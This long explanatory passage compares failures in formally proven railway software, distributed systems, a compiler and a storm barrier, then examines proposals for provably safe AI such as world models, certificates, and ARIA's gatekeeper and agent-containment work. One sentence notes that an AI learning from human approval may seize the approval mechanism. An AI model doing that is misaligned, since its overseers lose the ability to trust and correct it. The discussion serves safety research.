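The signallers checked the first line, which was true, but the second line was false. Ansaldo's developers had relied on the signallers' check to reach the required safety level, but RAIB found that the developers' design documents did not clearly define how the screen would get correct data.

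The supplier, Ansaldo, had already removed this weakness, though unintentionally, on a French high-speed line with a similar design. Track maintenance staff there would have had to confirm the restrictions after every restart, so engineers moved the restrictions into permanent memory. The same change was possible on the Cambrian lines, but Ansaldo considered it unnecessary because the signallers were checking the screen.

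RAIB writes that the European software standard uses "formal methods of verification and validation", by which it means a prescribed sequence of documents, checks and tests, not mathematical proof. Whether a proof of the server's program would have helped depends on the specification. If the specification assumed the database was intact, the proof would have been valid but would not have helped that night. If the specification covered corrupt data, the engineers would have had to decide how the program should handle it before they could complete the proof.

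A system-level proof would have had a better chance of finding the problem here than at Toulouse. To prove the third line of the argument, someone has to ask why the second is true, which leads them to the part of the program that both the upload and the screen depended on. They wouldn't need measurements on a wet slope to see that this part could fail.

### Hong Kong: an error in the program

On 18 March 2019, two trains without passengers collided at a crossover near Central station on Hong Kong's Tsuen Wan line, during an overnight test of new signalling. Thales supplied the system, which Railway Technology identified as SelTrac. The government's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD, 2019) traced the collision to a programming error the contractor made while correcting the software. When a standby computer took over from the main one, it did not set up the data for the crossover.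 According to *Train collision probe completed* (2019), the train protection system therefore could not stop two trains from entering the crossover at the same time.

This is an implementation error, if the specification required what one would expect:

a standby computer takes over ⇒ it holds the data for every crossover

Nothing in EMSD's stated cause suggests that Thales had proved the software. A proof that covered the takeover would have failed and exposed the mistake. A system-level proof might well have missed it, because, like ClearSy's proof for the Flushing line, it would probably have left out the program code and assumed that the standby computer worked as specified.

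The collision happened in a test, so it was not a failure in service. It still injured one driver, and the journalist Denise Tsang reported that it closed the line between Admiralty and Central for two days. The operator, MTR, blamed Thales for three errors in a 2017 software change, and the government warned MTR against relying too heavily on its contractor.

MTR had more trouble in May 2020 while testing new signalling from Siemens on its East Rail line. EMSD's *Investigation Results on Incidents of New Signalling System Testing* lists a blackout of the supervision system, a train that passed a signal at danger and a shutdown of the interlocking, all outside passenger hours. International Railway Journal's *Hong Kong East Rail Line signalling upgrade to launch following review* quotes investigators who found that Siemens and MTR had treated a known software problem as resolved when they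 had identified a correction but not yet made it.

### When stopping is not the end of the danger

In all three cases in service, something had stopped or restarted as a precaution shortly before the danger arose. This suggests that stopping trains whenever there is doubt may contribute to danger, which is a more serious objection than the usual one, that it inconveniences passengers.

Train 39 was standing at Bagatelle because it had missed its stopping mark, and a train that does so keeps its doors shut and waits for an order. The operator was busy with several other trains, and a fault from an earlier software update suppressed the alarm that should have drawn attention to this one. The order to depart went out at about the moment of impact. At La Milesse, another TGV had stopped automatically because its radio had failed. To keep the Rennes train moving, signallers sent it around the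 stopped TGV, over a crossover with a wrong limit that nobody had noticed in more than two years. On the Cambrian line, the precautionary restart erased the speed restrictions.

Such restarts happened there 10 to 12 times a year. At that rate, there had been about 70 since the line opened with the new signalling in 2011. Each delayed a few trains, and at least one removed a protection that people at level crossings relied on. In a statement in RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast lines* (2019), its chief inspector, Simon French, distinguished between incidents that had disrupted services and others that were potentially dangerous. The distinction is sound, but in this case a disruptive restart led to a dangerous incident.

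A safety proof can cover this if it includes the recovery. For the Cambrian restart, the proof would show that no train receives permission to move until the radio block centre holds every restriction in force. A proof that ends once all the trains have stopped omits the period when people use unfamiliar routes and manual checks to get them moving again.

A stopped train can also be dangerous. Of the 13 investigations that BEA-TT completed in 2025, the one about a TGV stranded for a long time in the Fréjus tunnel led to eleven recommendations, more than any other. Another examined a passenger train breakdown at Nuits that put people at risk.

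In Toulouse, doing without a doubtful assumption greatly reduced the capacity of the line during storms. After the collision, the operator introduced a "precaution mode" for storms, in which a train leaves a station only if the next station is empty. This prevents a repeat of the accident however slippery the track between the stations is, but it keeps trains further apart. Trains 39 and 18 had left their terminus 57 seconds apart, a rate of about 63 trains an hour. The run to Bagatelle from the station before it takes 75 seconds at the highest permitted speed. If each train has to wait until the one ahead has completed that run and left the platform, fewer than 48 trains an hour can get through.

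The operator finished roughening the tracks and recutting the grooves on the steep sections in June 2014, and then stopped using the mode for rainstorms. In repeat trials at Bagatelle after this work, trains braked at 2.2 to 2.4 m/s² and no wheels locked. By September 2016, no other French VAL network had been able to drop the precaution. BEA-TT had also asked Siemens to develop a way of measuring grip along the tracks, so that operators would know when the braking assumption was no longer true. BEA-TT lists that recommendation as closed only in 2025, after the networks had introduced either their own checks or extra maintenance.

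## Do proven systems outside the railways fail in the same places?

RATP counted 110 anomalies in Météor's software but published no list of them, so outsiders cannot sort them into specification errors and implementation errors. Computer scientists who tested other kinds of proven software have published the individual faults they found. If the railway pattern is general, those faults should lie in specifications, in assumptions about the software's surroundings and in unproven code.

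### Sixteen bugs in three proven systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent even if one crashes. They follow a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging updates, which programmers find hard to implement. Two of the prototypes, IronFleet and Verdi, make a group of servers behave like a single one. The third, Chapar, gives a weaker guarantee called causal consistency, under which nobody sees an effect without its cause.

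The search took more than eight months. The researchers read the code and specifications and formed hypotheses about what might be missing. They also built a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted writes to disk and returned spurious errors. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They found 16:

| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
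|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Interface to unproven code | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(One passage in the paper mentions four bugs in the tools, but the full list has three.)

The interface, or shim layer, passes messages and files between the proven program and the operating system. It is typically only a few hundred lines long, but the proof relies on assumptions about what it does.

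Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its programmers sent updates by UDP, which may lose messages or deliver them twice. In one test, client A set a value to "NA" and then to "Request". Client B read "Request" and wrote "Reply". The network then delivered A's first update again, and the server applied it again. Client C could now read B's reply but found "NA" where the request should have been, which causal consistency rules out. The proof applied to a reliable network, much as the braking calculation at Toulouse applied to a drier track.

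Three of Verdi's bugs concerned the disk. The server saved a snapshot of its data every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost the data. Another bug appeared when a restarting server could not open its snapshot, perhaps because too many files were open. The server treated the snapshot as missing and answered clients as if it had no data from before the crash. The radio block centre on the Cambrian line had similarly restarted without its speed restrictions.

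User input was another weak point in Verdi, which separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not check whether a client's text contained any. Part of one request could therefore be read as a second command. *Formal Methods in Industry*, by ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, states that formal methods are not sensitive to unanticipated inputs. That holds for the code covered by the proof, but in Verdi unproven code read the input first.

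One of the eleven bugs is hard to classify as an "interface" bug because it caused a crash inside the proven part of the system. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server ran a function to list everything the other had missed. The function called itself once for each entry until it ran out of a type of memory called the stack, and the leading server crashed. A tool had generated this function from proven code. The proof showed that the function returned the right list, but it assumed unlimited memory. Fonseca and colleagues reasonably blame the environment in which the code ran.

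Nine of the eleven interface bugs made servers crash or hang. The proofs for Verdi and Chapar covered only safety properties, which a server does not violate by failing to answer. The toy railway had the same weakness when a broken-down train kept block 7 reserved for ever. The weakness matters more for servers, because people replicate them to keep a service running.

### A missing property and a broken tool

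IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to execute each request only once. Suppose a client asks a counter to add 1, gets no answer and sends the request again. Most users would expect the servers to recognise the repetition:

number of times the servers execute request r ≤ 1

IronFleet's program recognised repeated requests, although its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this function by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed verification. They then combined the specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single operation could take the counter to any value.

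The developers replied that they had known about the gap, and that their definition of the guarantee did not include executing requests only once. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Whether this counts as an error depends on what users expected, and no proof can establish that. No user of the existing program got a wrong result. The danger, as with the unstated condition in Octys, is that someone could later change the program and trust the proof to catch mistakes.

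The other specification error was in an example program for Chapar's clients. The program was meant to check that anyone who could see a post could also see the photo uploaded before it. Instead it checked for the post, and ran that check only when the post was there, so the check always succeeded. SACEM's verifiers could make the same kind of mistake by writing an assertion that merely restated the code.

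The tool bugs were cruder. IronFleet's package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed at startup. The tool that ran the prover read the first line of output, found no errors there and stopped before the line about the crash. It then reported that verification had succeeded, even for a program that asserted something false. In another case, interrupting the verification produced a message that the files had passed. Both bugs came from treating the absence of reported errors as a completed proof, not from a fault in the prover's reasoning.

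Once someone thinks to test for these errors, it is easy to give the tool a false statement and check whether the tool rejects it. Fonseca and colleagues also wrote a program that disables pieces of code at random and reruns the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may not require what the disabled code did. ClearSy had used the same idea in reverse, removing an assumption from a model and checking that the proof failed. The random method can be slow. For one function in IronFleet, it took an average of 8,015 attempts to find a change that removed the protection against repetition but still let the proof succeed.

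### How much did the proofs help?

The bottom row of zeros is at least as important as the other rows. Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs and found none. They explain this by redundancy. A mistake in proven code survives only if the specification or the tool has a matching mistake that hides it. If a programmer makes a particular mistake with probability p, and the proof misses it with probability q, then

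chance that the mistake survives = p · q

With invented values of 1 in 10 and 1 in 20, the chance is 1 in 200. In unproven interface code, the chance stays at 1 in 10 until testing finds the mistake. The formula assumes that the two mistakes are independent, but someone who misunderstands what users need may write the same misunderstanding into both the specification and the program.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used distributed systems without such proofs. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They decline to compare bug totals between the proven and unproven systems, because the unproven ones have far more features and users.

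Even the comparison of 12 with zero is weaker than it looks, because the unproven systems have about 812,000 lines and the proven ones about 108,000. At the same rate per line, the proven systems would be expected to have 1.6 protocol bugs, and would have none by chance about one time in five. On the other hand, the 12 are only the bugs that people happened to report in one year, whereas a deliberate search of the proven systems found none. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, raised a different objection on a mailing list for safety engineers. He wanted to know which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The study does not show this, and doing so would require comparing the proven systems with systems checked just as hard by other means.

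IronFleet is more informative because its proof covered more than the others did. For example, its developers proved that every message fits into a UDP packet. Verdi's developers did not, and two of Verdi's bugs involved messages that were too large. Fonseca and colleagues found no interface bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unproven components. This suggests that engineers can remove some of these faults by including more of the system's surroundings in the proof, as ClearSy did when it added trains' real positions to its model of Urbalis 400.

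More recently, Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes faults in programs that implement Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses. The programmers could start from a formally verified model of the protocol but, unlike Verdi's developers, had no proof that their code followed it. Antithesis argues that such code is only as sound as its programmers' assumptions, whether the programmers are people or language models, and that the formal specification is itself incomplete. The faults arose in the step from model to program, which the programmers assumed was correct and which a B project would prove by refinement. Antithesis sells testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Against that interest, it also says that Raft programs would have had many orders of magnitude more bugs without a formal specification, though it offers no measurement for this.

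### A compiler that was hard to break

Testing C compilers gives a fairer comparison, because they all do the same job and researchers can give them the same tests. An optimising compiler translates a program and rearranges it to make it faster, and it can accidentally change the program's meaning. CompCert is an optimising compiler for a large part of C, and its developers proved that much of the compiler preserves the meaning of the programs it translates.

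*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used free compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Csmith found both kinds of error in each commercial compiler within a few hours.

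CompCert had faults too. One version mistranslated a function that returns the value of this comparison:

−1 <= (1 && x)

The right-hand side is either 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. CompCert's code returned 0 because it used an unsigned comparison, which doesn't allow for negative numbers and treats a 32-bit −1 as 4,294,967,295. The correct comparison is signed. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which reads the C program and prepares it for the rest of the compiler. Nobody had proved the front end correct. The proof assumed that it had interpreted the program correctly, so the proven part accurately translated the wrong comparison.

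Two further bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for it, which can hold numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The description omitted this limit because CompCert's developers assumed that the assembler, the next tool in the chain, would reject numbers that were too large. It did, so the specification error prevented CompCert from producing a program but did not lead to a wrong one. The researchers also found a handful of crashes. Fonseca and colleagues put the total for CompCert at 11 bugs.

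Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle end, where most of the optimisation takes place, in every compiler they tested except CompCert. CompCert's main developer extended its proof to cover some of the front-end conversions that had gone wrong. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find any mistranslations, even after about six years of processor time.

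This is the best evidence in this group that proof prevents errors, because Csmith was designed mainly to test the middle end and had found errors there in every other compiler tested. But Csmith did not generate programs with decimal fractions (floating-point numbers), text strings or functions that call themselves, among other things, so it would have missed faults in those areas.

*Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) reports that CompCert also allowed Airbus to improve the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12%. Programmers who distrust a compiler often switch off its optimisations, and a proof gives them a reason to leave the optimisations on. Siemens had dealt with the same distrust by having its coded processor check an ordinary compiler's results in every cycle.

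### The storm surge barrier at Rotterdam

The Maeslant barrier has two floating gates that close the shipping channel to Rotterdam during a storm. A computer system called BOS decides by itself when to close and open them. Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans (1999) explain in *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods* that people fail at tasks this complex about once in a thousand attempts, which the designers thought was too often.

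A closed barrier can be as dangerous as an open one. If it stays shut for too long, water from the Rhine builds up behind it, and the pressure could destroy it. BOS therefore has no safe state like that of a stopped train. Its software was allowed to fail to close the barrier less than once in 10,000 times, and to fail to open it less than once in 100,000. (Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, in *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods*, later gave 1 in 100,000 for both.)

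Engineers wrote 20,000 lines of formal specification and 450,000 lines of program code for BOS. They described its functions in Z and the interaction of its processes in Promela. They used the tool Spin to check the Promela models for deadlock, in which processes wait for each other forever, and these checks revealed significant errors and omissions in early designs. But Chaudron and colleagues state that the engineers did not completely prove any line of the code. Their only tool for the Z specifications checked notation and types, so they had to look for forgotten cases by hand.

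BOS went into operation in October 1998. In February 2006, a member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, cited letters from the province and the water board with alarming figures for the barrier as a whole. A study by the barrier's operator followed in October, Bijl (2006), in *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering*. The figures for a failure to close are:

| Chance of not closing | What it applies to |
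|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 10,000 | Target for the software, as given in 1999 |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | Requirement for the whole barrier |
| 1 in 9 | Whole barrier in practice, according to the letters cited in parliament |
| At most 1 in 100 | Whole barrier in the 2006–07 storm season, after improvements |

These figures do not divide the risk between software, machinery and maintenance, so the software's share of the shortfall is unknown. If BOS met its target, it contributed less than a thousandth of the 1-in-9 risk, but the target does not show how reliable BOS actually was. Much of the problem may have been outside the software, because the improvement programme that Bijl describes included a new way of managing and maintaining the barrier, based on the probability that its parts would fail. One member of parliament complained that the state secretary now expected people to solve the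 problem, although the barrier had been automated to eliminate human failure.

Engineers had also assumed that the barrier met the requirement of 1 in 1,000 when they calculated the water levels that the dikes behind it had to withstand. With a chance of 1 in 100, those levels rose by up to about 20 centimetres between the sea and Rotterdam, and the operator had to check the dikes again.

As on line 14, operating experience can't settle such figures quickly. The barrier closes for one test a year and very rarely for a storm. If its true chance of failure were 1 in 100, it would have a 79% chance of passing 24 yearly tests in a row. Even at 1 in 9, it would have about a 6% chance. Goorden and colleagues, some of whom work for the operator, report that BOS is still functioning as intended, but that is weak evidence about rare failures.

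They also report that nobody had formalised the rules by which BOS decides when and how to close the barrier. They later translated some of these rules into a formal model, with 95 requirements. To close the barrier, BOS first floods the docks in which the gates rest, and it notifies the harbour control centre beforehand. The researchers' first version of the rule was

BOS starts flooding the docks ⇒ the harbour centre has confirmed the message

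The first version of the rule required BOS, the system that controls the storm barrier, to receive confirmation of its message to the harbour centre before closing the barrier. Experts on BOS said this was wrong, because BOS should issue a warning and carry on if no confirmation arrives within a certain time. The corrected rule requires only that BOS has sent the message. Under the first version, a program that waited for the reply would have met its specification, even though a broken connection to the harbour centre could have kept the barrier open during a storm.

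The researchers' software guarantees that the modelled system can always reach a desired state. This would probably not have exposed the mistake, because the guarantee requires only that the confirmation can arrive, and in the model it can. The researchers found the error by asking people who knew what the barrier was for. Checking the original specification this way is getting harder, because the operator's industrial partners no longer know enough Z and Promela to understand it fully.

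### Where the faults were

The distributed systems and the compiler fit the railway pattern, though Verdi's stack overflow is a partial exception. The barrier fits less well, because it had little proof and its shortfall may not have come from software.

| System | What engineers proved | What failed | Where | Violated assumption or missing property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | Servers behave like one | One gap in the guarantee, three tool faults | Specification and verification tools | Nothing forbade executing a request twice; tools took silence for success |
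| Verdi | Servers behave like one | Eight bugs, mostly crashes | Interface, and one function generated from proven code | Disk writes are always complete; messages fit; memory is unlimited |
| Chapar | No effect without its cause | Three server bugs, one useless check | Interface and an example's specification | The network delivers every message once |
| Other Raft programs | A model of the protocol | Bugs in the programs | Step from model to code | The code follows the model |
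| CompCert | Much of the translation preserves meaning | Six mistranslations, two oversized numbers, a few crashes | Mainly the unproven front end and the processor description | The front end reads C correctly; the 16-bit limit was missing |
| Maeslant barrier | No deadlock in some design models; no code | Whole barrier less reliable than required | Software's share unknown | The barrier fails to close at most once in 1,000 times |

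## What do programmes for provably safe AI propose to prove?

Engineers could prove properties of the metro software and the CompCert compiler because people had written the code line by line. Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which acquire their behaviour through training, and nobody can work out everything a large network might do by examining the billions of numbers in it. Some researchers nevertheless want to give AI systems guarantees as strong as those for the metro software.

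The boldest proposal, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), concerns artificial general intelligence, AI that would match or surpass people at most tasks. It argues that such a system, however clever, cannot prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The checker for MetaMath, a library of formal mathematics, has only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let an AI they don't trust write both a program and its proof, as long as the AI does not write the checker.

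Under this proposal, powerful computers would run only programs that came with a proof of safety. Machines that synthesise DNA would also require such a proof, so a terrorist with an AI-designed virus would be stopped at several points. Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into discovering an algorithm, specifying what the program must do, writing the program and proving it. AI would do most of this work, but humans would remain responsible for the specification, with AI assistance. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the final programs will generally not be neural networks, because those are too messy to verify easily. Neural networks would do the learning, and other tools would turn what they had learned into ordinary code.

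Tegmark and Omohundro consider proof the only path to safety because of Gödel's completeness theorem. If a statement is true in every situation that a set of axioms allows, it can be proved from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of safety exists, some sequence of events must lead to harm, and a powerful AI may find it. This argument applies to the formal description of a machine, but an attacker has access to the machine itself. Attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of their chips, so Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the proofs to hardware.

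### World model, specification and verifier

Both men also contributed to a broader proposal by 17 researchers. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a family of approaches with three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world.
- The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a guarantee, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification in the world that the model describes.

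It doesn't matter how the AI system was built or whether people understand how it works. Given an action and the state of the world, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next, because people often can't put a number on their uncertainty. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the guarantee to hold in every case. ClearSy did much the same in its Octys models by letting trains speed up at any moment.

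In simplified form, the claim to prove is

for every behaviour m that the world model allows: P(violation, given m) ≤ p

A system-level proof for a metro also has this form. The world model is the set of assumptions about trains, track and staff. A violation is a collision or derailment, and p is 0. Railway engineers estimate separately how often the assumptions fail, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues would include such probabilities in the claim where they can.

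They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The last column of this table is a rough comparison with ClearSy's railway proofs and is not part of their scheme.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level | Railway system-level proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world | About 3 |
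| Specification | 0: none | 3: handwritten, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts | 3 |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that make the system fail | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check | 9 or 10 |

(Dalrymple and colleagues might rank the railway's world model higher, since they put models that engineers build by hand at 4 or 5.)

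Their worked examples range from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. For code translation, the specification is that the new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain security flaws. For a household robot, it is a list of chores and the requirement that no human comes to harm. They sketch a definition of harm, which they call "just a starting point". Under this definition, an event harms someone if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better one. To use the definition, someone has to put a value on every outcome and choose the default.

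### A battery with a certificate

Suppose a village clinic has solar panels and a battery. Every hour, a neural network trained to earn money decides whether to charge the battery or sell a unit of energy to the grid. Let k be the number of units in the battery above the reserve the clinic needs in a power cut.

In the world model, selling always lowers k by 1. Charging raises k by 1 with probability p, and otherwise k falls by 1 because the clinic has used more than the panels supplied. p may change from hour to hour but is always at least 2/3. The specification is that the chance of k reaching 0 within a year (8,760 hours) is at most 1 in 10,000.

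The guarantee takes the form of a certificate. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes this as an efficiently checkable argument that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification. Here it has two parts. One is a proof that the network sells only when k is at least 30. The other is a danger score,

V(k) = 2^(−k)

which is 1 when k is 0 and halves with every additional unit. After an hour of charging, the expected score is

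p · 2^(−k−1) + (1 − p) · 2^(−k+1) = 2^(−k) · (2 − 1.5p)

Since p is at least 2/3, the bracket is at most 1, so charging never raises the expected score. Selling doubles the score, but if k is at least 30, this adds no more than 2^(−30). If the year starts with k at 30, the expected score at the end is therefore at most

2^(−30) + 8,760 · 2^(−30) ≈ 0.000008

Once k reaches 0, we treat the score as staying at 1. The score is never negative, so the chance of k reaching 0 is at most the expected score. That chance is at most about 1 in 120,000, which meets the specification. In more complicated systems nobody can write down such a formula, so researchers train a second neural network to compute the score and then check that it has the required properties.

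Each part takes something for granted:

| Part | In the example | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Charging succeeds with probability at least 2/3, whatever has happened before | There are no long spells of fog, and the battery can deliver all the energy that its meter shows |
| Specification | The battery almost never falls to the reserve | The reserve is large enough for a real power cut, and nothing else about the controller matters |
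| Certificate | The network never sells when k is below 30, and the score rises slowly enough | The checker works, and the installed network is the one that engineers checked |

Suppose charging succeeds only half the time during a foggy week. If k starts at 30 and the network sells whenever it is allowed to, the chance of reaching 0 that week is about 4%. The certificate is still valid, like a proof based on the braking figure at Toulouse, but it assumes sunnier weather.

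Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such errors with a simple formula. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a property proved for certain within the model holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million per hour, the chance that the clinic's model is wrong at some point in the year could be up to 0.9%, about a thousand times the risk in the certificate. To keep the total risk below 1 in 10,000, the model would have to be wrong less than once in about 11,000 years, and no weather record could confirm that.

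They therefore also recommend monitoring the system while it runs for signs that the world model is wrong, and having a backup ready to take over. At the clinic, a monitor could count the failed charging hours and stop all sales. But even stopping them at the start of the foggy week would only cut the risk from 4% to 2%, so some danger would remain, as it did after the restart on the Cambrian line.

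### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has committed £59m to its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple launched the programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Ammann writes in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through "gatekeepers", which would check its outputs before they took effect.

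*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reported that nine teams across Britain worked on the applications. The programme's suggested domains included balancing the energy grid, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA also planned to spend £14.2m on software infrastructure and on ways for people to work with it, according to *ARIA*, a funding notice from Innovate UK Business Connect.

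The plan changed twice, both times because AI was improving faster than ARIA had expected. The first change came in November 2025, when ARIA stopped a competition, shortly before applications closed, for teams to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the competition's £18m to tools for modelling and proof.

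In 2026 ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. It had hoped that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but concluded that this hope had proved false. A gatekeeper gives little protection if people can use an equally powerful AI without one. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. In its call for proposals, the agency pointed to serious flaws in well-protected operating systems and argued that AI was making such flaws much easier to find and exploit.

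ARIA offered £20m for this work, in eight-week sprints, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. By December 2026 it was providing £22m for eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

The programme's stated aim has changed considerably. In April 2025, ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, gave the aim as developing safety standards for "transformational AI". By December 2026, ARIA wanted to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems. Much of the new work uses AI to prove that other software is secure, which is a different task from proving that an AI system is safe. But existing projects on physical systems continue, and Ammann still lists such systems among the programme's later targets.

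By May 2026, Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, had succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he had become its technical advisor. In early December the web page still announced her appointment but no longer listed a director on the team. Matt Clifford resigned as chair of the agency in September over a role at Anthropic, an AI company, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

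### Four different things to prove

"Provably safe AI" can refer to a proof about any of four things, and success with one may reveal little about the others. At the clinic, they look like this:

| What engineers prove something about | Statement to prove | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by an AI | The program sells only when k is at least 30 | Whether 30 is enough |
| A neural network | For every k below 30 and every price, the network's output is "charge" | Whether 30 is enough, and whether the meter is right |
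| A checking program | Whatever the network chooses, the checker replaces "sell" with "charge" when k is below 30 | Whether the rule blocks everything dangerous |
| An AI's goals | The network aims at what the clinic's staff intend | How to write this as a formula |

A network trained only to earn money, which would empty the battery to do so, could still operate behind a proven checker. The checker would protect the clinic only from the one danger that someone had specified.

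**Code written by an AI.** This is the most advanced of the four, because engineers can apply the methods they use for code written by people. In its HACMS programme, the American defence research agency DARPA had experts attack real systems with formally verified components, including a manned helicopter, and the components withstood the attacks. But the effort of proving software has grown steeply with its size, and AI now produces code very quickly. Ammann cites a test in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job estimated to take an engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects are meant to test whether AI can also produce proofs for software in everyday use.

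Researchers have proved properties of some neural networks, usually about how their outputs relate to their inputs. The clinic's network is an easy case because there are only 29 values of k between 0 and 30. If the network distinguishes 1,000 prices, a computer can try all 29,000 combinations. By contrast, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words can receive about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten words. Even for a network that controls a power grid, Ammann warns that a direct proof of stability may be out of reach, and ARIA hopes trained certificates will work instead. These would establish a property of the grid, such as its stability, but not that a chatbot never gives harmful advice.

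One proposal is to prove a **checking program** that stops an AI from taking dangerous actions. Railways have used proven on-board software for decades to brake speeding trains, whatever the driver intends. This works well because the danger is easy to state and braking is usually safe. A checker for an AI that can send messages, write programs or order chemicals needs a definition of a dangerous action, and whether an action is dangerous may depend on what other people do afterwards. ARIA's work on containing AI agents takes this approach, but it had only recently been funded in late 2026. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposed chips, which would run only proven programs, would also be checkers, on a much larger scale.

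**An AI's goals.** Nobody has proved that an advanced AI has the goals its developers intended, and there is no generally accepted statement of what such a proof would have to show. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an AI can fail to adopt a goal even if people specified it correctly. For instance, an AI that learns from human approval may learn to take control of the approval mechanism. Requiring instead that an AI never give advice it believes to be harmful would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who very much doubted that anyone could prove in advance that a practical AGI "would never veer too far from its initial goal". Guaranteed Safe AI mostly avoids the problem by judging what a system does.

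### When proofs become cheap

Tegmark and Omohundro were counting on AI to make proofs easier to produce, and progress was already fast when they wrote. In 2020 an AI from OpenAI proved 56.5% of the theorems in MetaMath, and in 2022 one from Meta proved 82.6%. In November 2025 Dalrymple told ARIA that AI might make it faster and cheaper to produce the kind of verified software that HACMS had tested.

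On Météor, Matra's engineers had to prove by hand the lemmas that their tool could not. If AI takes over this work, engineers can prove much more of a system, including the interface code, which contained most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found.

Making proofs easier to produce does not make it easier to choose what to prove. This choice is rarely the problem in mathematics, because even a theorem with an enormous proof can have a short statement. Scientific American describes the theorem that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, as quite simple. It puts the proof at 10,000 to 15,000 pages, spread over hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors.

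The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians have agreed on it for centuries:

for all whole numbers a, b, c ≥ 1 and n ≥ 3: aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

For the clinic's battery, someone has to decide how large the reserve should be, what risk is acceptable and what else could go wrong. A faster prover doesn't answer these questions. They don't arise for a mathematical theorem, because nobody has to check with the people it affects that it is what they wanted.

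Automating all the modelling and proof on the Flushing line would have saved ClearSy only a third of the effort. Most of the rest went into working out with experts why trains could not collide. But doing the proofs also improved that understanding. If an AI proves a weak statement within minutes, engineers lose a chance to notice that it is weak. However, they also have time to remove each assumption in turn and run the proof again, which may show that a statement requires less than they thought.

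Ammann expects that as proof scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA is therefore funding tools that help people write specifications and find hidden assumptions in them.

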